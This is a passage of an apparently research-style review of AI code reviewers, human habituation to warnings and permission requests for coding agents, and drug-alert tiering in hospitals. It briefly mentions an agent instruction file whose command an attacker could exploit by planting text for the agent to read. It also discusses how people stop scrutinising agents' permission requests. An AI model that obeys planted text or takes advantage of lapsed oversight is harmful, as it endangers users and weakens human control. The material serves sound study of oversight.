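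*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen when a reviewer's comments do lean towards form. It covers 2,870 pull requests that changed a different kind of file, the agent instruction file, which tells a coding agent how to behave in a project. A mistake in such a file can be dangerous. One gave an agent access to a command that, a maintainer warned, an attacker could exploit by planting text where the agent would read it.

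In these reviews, 19.0% of AI comments concerned structure or formatting, compared with 2.8% of human comments. Human reviewers more often pointed out that something was missing (24.6% vs. 5.4%) or factually wrong (7.8% vs. 2.5%). Security comments were nearly equally common, at 1.6% for humans and 1.8% for AI.

A follow-up test suggests that formatting did not distract the AI reviewers from more important matters. The researchers gave three agents 446 of the pull requests, along with the full project, and checked whether the agents would raise the same 1,912 concerns that people had. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. Codex, which did worst, wrote fewer than 600 characters in about a third of its reviews, often a single sentence dismissing the change, so trivia was not crowding serious concerns out of its reviews. The agents also raised almost none of the formatting concerns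 that people had raised (2 out of 76 at best).

In a third of the pull requests in the same study, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Most instruction files arrived in pull requests that also changed other files, usually code, so reviewers had more familiar material to look at. The rest of the change drew their attention away from the instruction file, but it was not necessarily trivial.

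### Do AI reviewers catch serious faults more often?

If minor faults distracted AI reviewers, we might expect them to do poorly on severe bugs. Two benchmarks found the reverse.

*CR-Bench* tested two kinds of agent, each with two models, on 174 past pull requests that had introduced a known bug. All four combinations had their highest recall on high-severity bugs, though even the best combination had an overall recall of only 33%. Only about 12 of the 174 bugs were low-severity, so the comparison with those bugs is weak.

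*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger and more recent benchmark, CRBugBench, with 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Half the tasks contain bugs that human reviewers caught before the change was merged, and half contain bugs that people discovered afterwards. The researchers added 800 tasks from a large company's private code. An agent receives the change without being told that it contains a bug, and writes a list of findings ranked by severity. Recall is the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the first five findings.

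The best agent tested, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later. Its overall recall was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. On the private code, agents' recall was up to 25.5 percentage points lower.

Yang and colleagues then estimated how each feature of a bug or change affects the odds of detection when the other features stay the same. The odds are the chance that an agent catches the bug divided by the chance that it misses it. An odds ratio above 1 means detection is more likely. The last column below converts each ratio into the chance of detection for a bug that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

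| Difference between otherwise similar cases | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines alone | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change covers one more type of file, such as tests or configuration | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is much larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
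| The bug affects usability, not function | 0.45 | 31% |

The agents were more likely to catch severe bugs than less severe ones, and the researchers suggest this is because developers train and instruct them to focus on serious problems. Under the experiment's standard instructions, the agents were to report only important findings. The result may not hold for an agent whose instructions give a naming rule and a dose limit equal weight. CRBugBench also excludes style, naming and other small points, so the "less severe" bugs are still real bugs.

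The lower rows of the table are better evidence that attention can be diluted. Agents miss more when a change is large or contains several types of file. They also do badly at reviewing bug fixes, and Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. In all these cases the agent has more code or another task to handle, rather than additional cosmetic checks.

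Agents also often opened the faulty file and still missed the bug. They opened the file in 95.6% of runs and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In about a quarter of runs, the agent commented on the right file but reported the wrong problem. Some of those comments may have been trivial, but nothing in the results suggests that the agent would have found the bug without making them.

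Human reviewers in the benchmark were worse than agents at catching severe bugs and better at catching maintainability problems. The way the benchmark selects bugs may exaggerate this difference, and with it the case for leaving the serious checks to AI. A bug that slips past human review enters the data only if someone later reports it, and people are more likely to report severe bugs than minor ones.

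People and agents also catch different bugs. The human reviews caught half of the bugs by design, the best agent caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. This total combines past human reviews with new AI ones, so the human reviewers had not seen the agent's comments. If they had, and had looked mainly at the code the agent commented on, as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did, the combined figure would probably have been closer to the agent's own.

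### Asking for more findings

A team can test whether minor findings displace serious ones in a model's output by asking the model for more findings. Yang and colleagues did this with four models, replacing the standard instructions with a request for a comprehensive list, again ranked by severity. The lists grew by 40% to 75%. Recall within the first five findings rose by four to six percentage points for three of the models. It hardly changed for Claude Opus 5, which already produced the longest lists.

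Recall within the first five findings mostly rose because the models were good at ranking, so additional minor findings generally did not push the known bugs down the list. Of the known bugs that agents found, 89% appeared among the first three findings. The order matters when a team limits the number of comments. With a limit of three, minor findings in a poorly ranked list would displace serious ones. For bugs that reviewers had caught before merging, Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 86.0% within its first ten findings, 71.2% within three and 48.3% with only one.

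This experiment did not count false positives, but *CR-Bench* did in a similar test. One of its agents reviews each change once, and the other rechecks its own review for missed bugs. With GPT-5.2, the second approach raised recall from 27% to 33%, but the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant rose from 16% to 34%. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, recall rose from 18% to 28%, and more than half of the comments were noise. Asking a model to look for more problems may therefore help it find serious bugs but give a person more comments to sort through. The models in *CR-Bench* are older, and newer ones may add less noise.

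### One criterion per call or the whole list at once

Teams that use a language model as a judge often give it a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output. The model can judge all the criteria in one request or each criterion in a separate request, which would take 43 requests for the dosing service's 43 checks.

The main worry about judging everything together is the halo effect, in which one judgement influences another. If a change is neatly laid out and well named, the model may be more likely to accept its dose calculation as correct. If the change is untidy, the model may report faults that are not there. Separate calls reduce this risk because the model does not give its verdict on layout just before its verdict on the dose. Some risk remains because the model still sees how tidy the code is.

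As a rough illustration of the halo's effect, suppose a model catches 90% of dangerous faults in changes that also have cosmetic faults, but only 80% in changes that have none. In the earlier example, each of the 40 cosmetic checks fires on 2% of changes, so about 45% of changes pass them all. If dangerous changes are as likely to pass as others, the model's overall catch rate is about 86%. If the agent runs an automatic formatter and fixes its variable names before review, nearly every change passes and the catch rate approaches 80%. Removing cosmetic faults before review would then save reviewers time, but the halo would affect more changes.

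There are also reasons to judge criteria together. When a variable called "dose_mg" holds micrograms, the naming fault is a clue to a possible overdose, and a model that judges only arithmetic might not use it. Separate calls also cost more, since the model has to read the change each time. And giving a model a single criterion may push it to report something even when nothing is wrong. *CR-Bench* attributes the noise from GPT-5 mini to this kind of pressure, because the agent repeatedly asked it for missed bugs.

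Individual cases suggest that an AI reviewer's judgement on one point can influence its judgement on another. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the pull request description. In another, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. In the study of instruction files, one agent praised a file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that did not exist. These are anecdotes, and in the first, the models were misled by the code author's text rather than by their own verdict on another criterion.

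Yang and colleagues made the closest measured comparison, testing several ways of organising a review with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a coordinating agent divided the review into directions to explore and could give each to its own sub-agent. In another, three agents each reviewed the whole change and a coordinator merged their findings.

| Set-up | Recall, bugs caught before merging | Recall, bugs found later | Average cost per review |
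|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard instructions | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One agent, comprehensive list | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three whole reviews, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Review divided among sub-agents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |

Dividing the work lowered recall by 3.7 percentage points for one group of bugs and raised it by 6.0 for the other. Three full reviews cost about as much as the divided review and did better on average. A single agent asked for a longer list did better still, at a quarter of the cost. With 500 tasks in each group, differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but these results show no sign that looking for everything at once does much harm.

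This is indirect evidence about rubrics, because the sub-agents searched for bugs in different directions rather than each applying one fixed criterion. A model searching for an unknown fault may behave differently from one answering 43 specific yes-or-no questions. To measure a halo effect, a team would have to ask the model the same safety question about the same change, alone and alongside the cosmetic questions, and see how often its answer changed.

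## Do frequent warnings and approval requests build a habit of overriding?

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It does little harm if the person who reviews the dosing service's changes stops reading warnings about line length. It is dangerous if the weakened response carries over to a warning about the maximum dose, even though the reviewer may never have seen one before. Psychologists call this carry-over generalisation, and cosmetic warnings can build a habit of overriding safety-critical ones only if it happens.

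*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes habituation to a mental model. A person forms the model on first seeing a signal and unconsciously compares later signals with it. The closer the match, the less attention the person gives the later signal. The model fades during a break from the signal, so the response partly recovers. A signal that looks different also gets attention again.

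In an appendix, Vance and colleagues classify habituation as non-associative learning, meaning that a person's response to a signal changes without them linking it to any particular outcome. Habituation therefore differs from the distrust that false positives cause, and reviewers could still habituate to a gate whose cosmetic findings were all correct.

### Repeated warnings and look-alike warnings

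The 2018 article reports two experiments. In the first, 15 people had their brains scanned and their gaze tracked on five consecutive days. They saw 40 security warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half changed in colour, symbol or animation. As the warnings recurred, activity fell in brain areas that process images, and participants' eyes rested on fewer points (9.1 per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth). Attention partly recovered overnight and declined more slowly for the warnings that changed.

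The second experiment measured decisions. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions the app wanted. Most notices listed only harmless permissions, such as changing the wallpaper. About a third included one the researchers had told participants to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. When the notices always looked the same, the refusal rate for these risky apps fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks. When the appearance kept changing, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

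Each additional notice cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same and 1.2% when it varied, according to the researchers' statistical model. These small effects accumulated because participants saw about 71 notices each. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that they would refuse the next risky app.

This set-up resembles a mixed gate, because harmless and dangerous requests arrived in the same form. However, every participant received the mixture, so we can't tell whether dangerous requests alone would have caused the same decline. The supposedly risky apps were also harmless, so participants who ignored a notice saw nothing bad happen, and some may have reasonably concluded that the notices were exaggerated.

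Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested generalisation more directly in *The Fog of Warnings*. They asked 600 online participants to classify pictures of Batman as animated or photographic. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" to dismiss a notice reporting their score. They soon dismissed these notices much faster, and their response times levelled off after about four notices.

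Each participant then saw one of four imitation Firefox security messages or, as a control, a picture of a duck. Half saw it after the first picture, before any score notices, and the rest saw it after the fifteenth, by which time they had dismissed 14 notices. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the researchers' model.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score notice | Accepted with no earlier notices | Accepted after 14 notices | Odds ratio |
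|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% | 2.60 |
| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% | 1.95 |
| Save a program | Slight | 3% | 3% | 1.00 |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% | 0.59 |

The score notices made people more likely to accept the two messages that looked similar, but not the two that looked different. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, because participants who saw the duck after 14 notices reacted no faster than those who saw it at the start.

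The estimates are imprecise, though. The odds ratio for the location message could plausibly be between 1.20 and 5.62, and the result for the extension is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The messages differed in subject as well as appearance. People in a hurry may agree to share their location but still hesitate over a program that could infect their computer, whatever the two messages look like. If so, reviewers might stay alert to a finding about an overdose after dismissing many about layout. Showing the same warning in two designs would separate the effect of appearance from that of subject.

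A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. Making warnings look different from ordinary notifications, or having people respond to them differently, reduced the carry-over. The article also argues that carry-over may occur even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If that holds for code review, labeling an otherwise identical comment "critical" may not be enough to keep reviewers' attention.

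### Why many browser users still heed warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people who use the web every day often heed the warnings they see. If habituation spread easily from one warning to another, we would expect them to ignore most of them. The study covered 25.4 million warnings that users were free to ignore, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who shared their usage statistics.

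Users clicked through 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, but 33% of SSL warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity.

Chrome's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a habit of overriding one kind of warning spreads strongly to others. Its users saw 16.7 million SSL warnings and 6.4 million malware or phishing warnings, all of which filled the whole page. They ignored most of the SSL warnings but heeded more than three quarters of the others. Akhawe and Felt found no difference in these rates when they excluded people who had seen more than one kind of warning. We would expect this if habits did not spread, but also if few people had seen more than one kind.

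Accuracy is one likely reason for the difference. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a harmless site with a faulty configuration could trigger an SSL warning. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work that found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered one.

Users showed some signs of habituation to SSL warnings. In Chrome, the most common error, a certificate from an untrusted issuer, accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warning faster. About half had done so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. But a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors may already have decided that the site is safe.

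Override rates also depend on how often a system repeats the same warning. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices. Similarly, a gate that flags an already accepted variable name on every revision will have a higher override rate, even if nobody has become less careful.

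In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning. The reasons varied with context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. However, people may not be able to report habituation accurately, since it happens largely without their noticing.

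### Do reviewers approve more of agents' work over time?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation among people who review agents' pull requests. The study followed 400 people on public GitHub projects over seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten such pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

The researchers divided the reviews into tenths according to the reviewer's experience. Between the first tenth and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

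Individual reviewers may have changed less than the rise of 14.5 percentage points suggests. Yu and colleagues appear to have pooled the reviews and sorted them by how many each reviewer had already done, and only the most active reviewers reach a fiftieth review. If those reviewers approved more from the start, the approval rate would be higher in the last tenth even if nobody had changed. Comparing the first and second halves of each reviewer's own record avoids this problem. On that measure, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved less than half the time.

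Reviewers may have approved more because the agents improved. All four agents that the researchers compared received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They do offer several arguments against this explanation:

- **Experience and date.** In their statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicts approval and the calendar date does not. But the two increase together for any one person, and half of the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews, so it is hard to separate them.
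- **Size.** The typical pull request did not get smaller. It could still have contained fewer mistakes.
- **Human authors.** Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same divergence.
- **Several agents.** Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, about 9 to 10 percentage points each. An improvement in only one agent could not explain this. However, all three may have improved, or people may have learned which tasks to give them.

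Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people who had gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because many comments are objections. Someone who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write, so better code would also lead to fewer comments.

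The median time between when a pull request opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is also inconclusive because it includes time spent waiting in a queue. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent looking at the code.

The study also did not vary or record the severity of faults. Reviewers may have let dangerous changes through more often, or they may have stopped objecting to names and layout, which could have left them more attention for serious faults. The data also do not include what automated checks had reported about each change, so they cannot show whether approving a pull request meant overriding a finding.

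### When agents ask for permission

Agents also ask people for approval before acting. For example, a coding agent may pause to ask a developer for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Users are more critical of the plans the agent presents for approval, and reject 39% of them. Their readiness to accept commands has therefore not made them accept everything the agent proposes. Plans may not trigger the same habit because they look different from permission requests, but they also give users more to disagree with than routine commands do.

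Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see how they would respond to dangerous permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This fits the idea that routine requests weaken the response to a dangerous one that looks the same. It is not conclusive, because the testers who reached 50 may have been those who clicked through requests quickly, which would explain some of the decline. Habits formed during the session cannot explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit from their normal work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about a test environment that was not theirs. Anthropic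 published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Frequent requests can also lead people to turn a gate off. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests disabled. These settings suppress requests to approve dangerous actions as well as routine ones, however attentive the user is. The Objective-C developers at Google who hid every style finding missed less, because they still received other kinds of findings.

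In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so respondents seem to take some account of risk.

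Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

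Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, as the dosing service's team does, reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

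These are self-reports, and the associations do not show that frequent requests caused the lack of scrutiny. Approving an action without close review can also be sensible, for example when the agent works in an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage.

### Justified and reflexive overrides

An override is justified if the person has considered the finding and has good reason to believe it is wrong or does not matter in this case. It is reflexive if the person would have proceeded regardless of what the finding was. Both produce the same click, so high override rates, which hospitals also record for drug alerts, do not show which kind is more common.

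Suppose an agent makes 1,000 permission requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses 9 of the dangerous requests and mistakenly refuses 21 harmless ones. A careless reviewer refuses 30 at random, including an average of only 0.3 dangerous requests. Both reviewers accept 97% of requests, the same share as Claude Code's users.

The two reviewers look different once we separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The careful reviewer refuses 90% of the dangerous requests and about 2% of the harmless ones, while the careless reviewer refuses 3% of each. By the end of long sessions, the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have been close to the careless reviewer, refusing about 5% of dangerous commands. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all requests, but they are a different group of people from the testers.

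The same comparison could show what happened to the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study. If the agents had improved and the reviewers were as careful as before, the reviewers would approve more pull requests overall but still reject the same share of dangerous ones. If the reviewers had stopped looking, they would reject dangerous changes hardly more often than safe ones. To tell which happened, someone would have to judge a sample of approved and rejected changes without knowing the reviewers' decisions. Planting known faults is another way to find out, but reviewers who know about the practice may become more careful than usual.

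The speed of an override is weaker evidence of habit. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left the site did so within 3.5 seconds. Some of the fast clicks were probably reflexive, but a person who already knows the site can make a justified decision just as quickly. It would be more useful to know whether a reviewer opened the affected code before overriding a finding, and what reason they gave.

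These data could show that people override findings reflexively, but not that cosmetic findings caused the habit. To test that, researchers would have to randomly vary how many cosmetic findings each reviewer sees before a dangerous one, as Vance and colleagues did with score notices and security messages.

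## Does ranking alerts by severity make people heed the serious ones?

Hospitals have come closer than software teams to testing whether minor alerts weaken the response to serious ones. Some have changed how their prescribing software presents minor alerts, and researchers have compared how doctors responded to the rest. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of known dangers, such as drug interactions, allergies and excessive doses. If it finds a match, it usually shows an alert that the doctor must respond to before the order goes through. The doctor can accept the alert by dropping or changing the order, or override it, sometimes after giving a reason.

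The databases usually give each drug interaction a severity level. A hospital can present all alerts the same way or in tiers. A tiered system might block the most dangerous combinations, require doctors to give a reason for overriding moderate ones, and show the mildest as a note on the screen. The software logs each alert and response, so researchers can compare how doctors treat similar alerts presented in different ways.

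### What an override rate can show

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared overrides with patients' records and treatment guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

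A high override rate does not prove harm, because the doctor often knows something the software doesn't consider. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In one reviewed study, doctors overrode 60.2% of drug-interaction alerts, and the assessors thought only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. In another, set in intensive care, doctors overrode 91.9%, and the assessors thought 82% of the overrides were appropriate. The second study had a much higher override rate but fewer inappropriate overrides, about 17 per 100 alerts compared with 53 in the first. The patients and assessors differed, so we can't conclude that the second group of doctors was more careful.

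There is less evidence on actual injuries. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study that reported outcomes for allergy alerts. In that study, overridden alerts seldom led to harm. But Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite research that links inappropriate overrides of medication alerts to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

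The reasons doctors record don't reliably show whether they considered an alert. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) reports on alerts in 31 primary care practices around Boston. For one pair of drugs, doctors chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times, although the alert recommended no change of dose. Masud and colleagues studied a hospital where physicians said informally that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, because they expect the alert to be wrong.

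### Two hospitals, with and without tiers

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from two academic hospitals over the same year. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one presented the alerts in tiers.

| Share of alerts accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
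|---|---|---|
| All severity levels | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The top-tier alerts were hard stops, which nobody can override, so the 100% acceptance rate does not measure doctors' attention. In Paterno's earlier account of the tiered design, the button to continue stays inactive until the doctor agrees to discontinue the other drug. Top-tier alerts were also rare, at 0.2% of alerts, or about 64 of the 31,876 at the tiered hospital, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009). The 34% acceptance rate at the other hospital is more informative, because doctors there could override these alerts.

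The moderately severe alerts provide a fairer comparison because doctors could override them at both hospitals. The main difference was how often other alerts interrupted them. The tiered hospital showed the mildest alerts only as notes, while the untiered one required doctors to respond to every alert and type a reason for each override. Patient Safety Solutions states that the untiered hospital did not interrupt doctors at all, but this contradicts Paterno's description of the system. A presentation slide on the comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the higher acceptance of moderate alerts at the tiered hospital to fewer interruptions and therefore less fatigue.

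Tiers can remove a large share of interruptions. In the practices Paterno studied, which used the tiered design, 76.9% of 16,603 alerts were in the lowest tier, which does not interrupt. If the hospitals had a similar mix, doctors without tiers would have faced more than four times as many interruptions as doctors with them. This resembles the difference between a mixed gate and one that treats minor findings as advisory.

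But tiers may not explain the whole difference of 19 percentage points. The hospitals had different doctors and patients, and Paterno and colleagues did not compare acceptance at the tiered hospital before and after it introduced tiers, so its doctors may have been more receptive all along. Acceptance also varies a lot with the setting, even when the tiers are the same. Doctors in the primary care practices, which used the same tiers and database as the tiered hospital, accepted 46% of moderately severe alerts, 17 points more than the hospital's doctors did.

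Acceptance also depends on which drugs are involved. Among the 15 most frequent moderately severe drug pairs in the practices, it ranged from 28% to 91%. A hospital whose doctors prescribed more of the pairs that are easy to avoid would have a higher acceptance rate even if its doctors were no more attentive.

An earlier study, *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006), covers 31 Boston-area practices that used a selective set of alerts. Only 29% of the alerts interrupted doctors, who accepted 67% of those. That rate is high for prescribing software, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the acceptance was due to the tiers and how much to choosing better alerts.

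### What happened when hospitals removed minor alerts

Comparing the same hospital before and after a change avoids some of these problems. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that had never shown mild alerts. In January 2014 it switched off its intermediate alerts and kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. Doctors and other staff dropped 5.3% of the orders with alerts before the change and 7.4% after it.

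One order could trigger several alerts in the same window, and staff accepted or overrode them together. Knight and colleagues therefore also analysed orders with only one alert, to see which kind of alert staff were responding to.

| Type of alert | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
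| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but this doesn't show that staff paid more attention to severe alerts, because the earlier figure includes intermediate alerts and the later one does not. Suppose staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and the number of severe alerts was about the same before and after the change. They would then have accepted about 175 severe alerts in the first period, leaving 223 acceptances among roughly 14,750 intermediate alerts, or 1.5%. The average would have risen once intermediate alerts were excluded, without anybody changing their behaviour. Knight and colleagues do not give separate acceptance rates for the two severity levels before the change, so this remains possible.

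The number of interaction alerts that staff accepted also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of the lost acceptances may have led to needless changes, but others may have prevented harm. A hospital that judges a change to its alerts only by the acceptance rate would miss this drop.

Duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of whether minor alerts affect the response to the rest, because the hospital didn't change the rules for them. Légat and colleagues suggest that fatigue from one type of alert may reduce doctors' response to others. If so, removing thousands of interaction alerts should have raised acceptance of both types, but acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change and acceptance of allergy alerts fell.

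This is evidence against a strong spillover, but the hospital had removed only some of the clutter. Duplicate alerts appeared whenever a patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even for drugs that staff routinely reordered several times a day. After the change, duplicate alerts made up 77% of single alerts. All alerts used the same font and colour, and staff had to open a separate window to see how severe an interaction was. Five months may also be too short for people to regain trust in alerts they have learned to dismiss.

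Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston recorded acceptance separately for each tier, which allows a cleaner comparison. In 2015 its outpatient clinics moved from tiered software to a commercial system in which every interaction alert interrupted the doctor. In March 2016 the hospital switched off the lowest tier, which roughly halved the number of interaction alerts. Over the next six months, acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. Because these rates were measured within each tier, the increases cannot be explained by the removal of minor alerts from the average. They are consistent with less alert fatigue, but doctors still overrode nearly nine in ten of the most severe alerts.

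The old system had also shown each alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug and required a separate response to it. The new one showed alerts in a batch when the doctor signed the orders, and a single click could override them all. By then the doctor had done most of the work and had more reason to carry on. Acceptance fell steeply after the switch, even for drug pairs that both systems flagged, and rose only a little when minor alerts were later removed. The number of alerts seems to have mattered less than how and when they appeared.

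Results from other hospitals are mixed. Knight and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to reduce alerts, neither of which changed the acceptance rate, and two studies that found no association between the number of alerts and how many of them doctors accept.

### When severity makes little difference

When serious alerts arrive among minor ones, several studies found only small differences in how often doctors accept each kind. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low-severity ones. One study in the review by Poly and colleagues found that doctors overrode 96% of alerts about major interactions and 95.6% of interaction alerts overall.

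Masud and colleagues found much the same for allergies when they analysed 101,492 alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about other reactions.

These figures may not show that doctors ignore severity, because the alerts had other weaknesses. The prescribed drug was the same as the one in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts. The rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug, often after someone had recorded the allergy. A doctor who overrides an alert about a life-threatening reaction may know that the patient has taken the drug safely. But the override rate was so high that some prescribers were probably overriding alerts without reading them.

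*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* also found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. Acceptance of high-severity alerts ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the classes of drug involved, while acceptance differed by only a few percentage points between severity levels. Doctors have good reason to treat some alerts of the same severity differently.

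Doctors seem to take account of how ill the patient is. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where alerts appear as a line of text within the order, without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for patients in the most urgent category and 68.6% for those in the least urgent.

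The overall override rate in Seoul was 63.8%, lower than in many hospitals whose alerts interrupt. Advisory alerts can therefore have some influence, although an alert counted as heeded if the doctor changed the order after it appeared, for whatever reason. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study by Lo and colleagues in which non-interruptive reminders to order laboratory tests had no effect. Doctors sometimes had to leave the prescribing screen to order the test, and the extra work may have discouraged them.

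### The risks of hard stops

Since labels have so little effect, a hospital may prefer to make its most serious alerts impossible to override. A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals shows the danger of doing so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises the trial, which the two and their colleagues published in 2010. The alert it tested warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic, because together they can cause serious bleeding.

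The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one, a software alert blocked the second drug unless the clinician phoned the pharmacist or recorded that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them about the combination, as the hospital already required.

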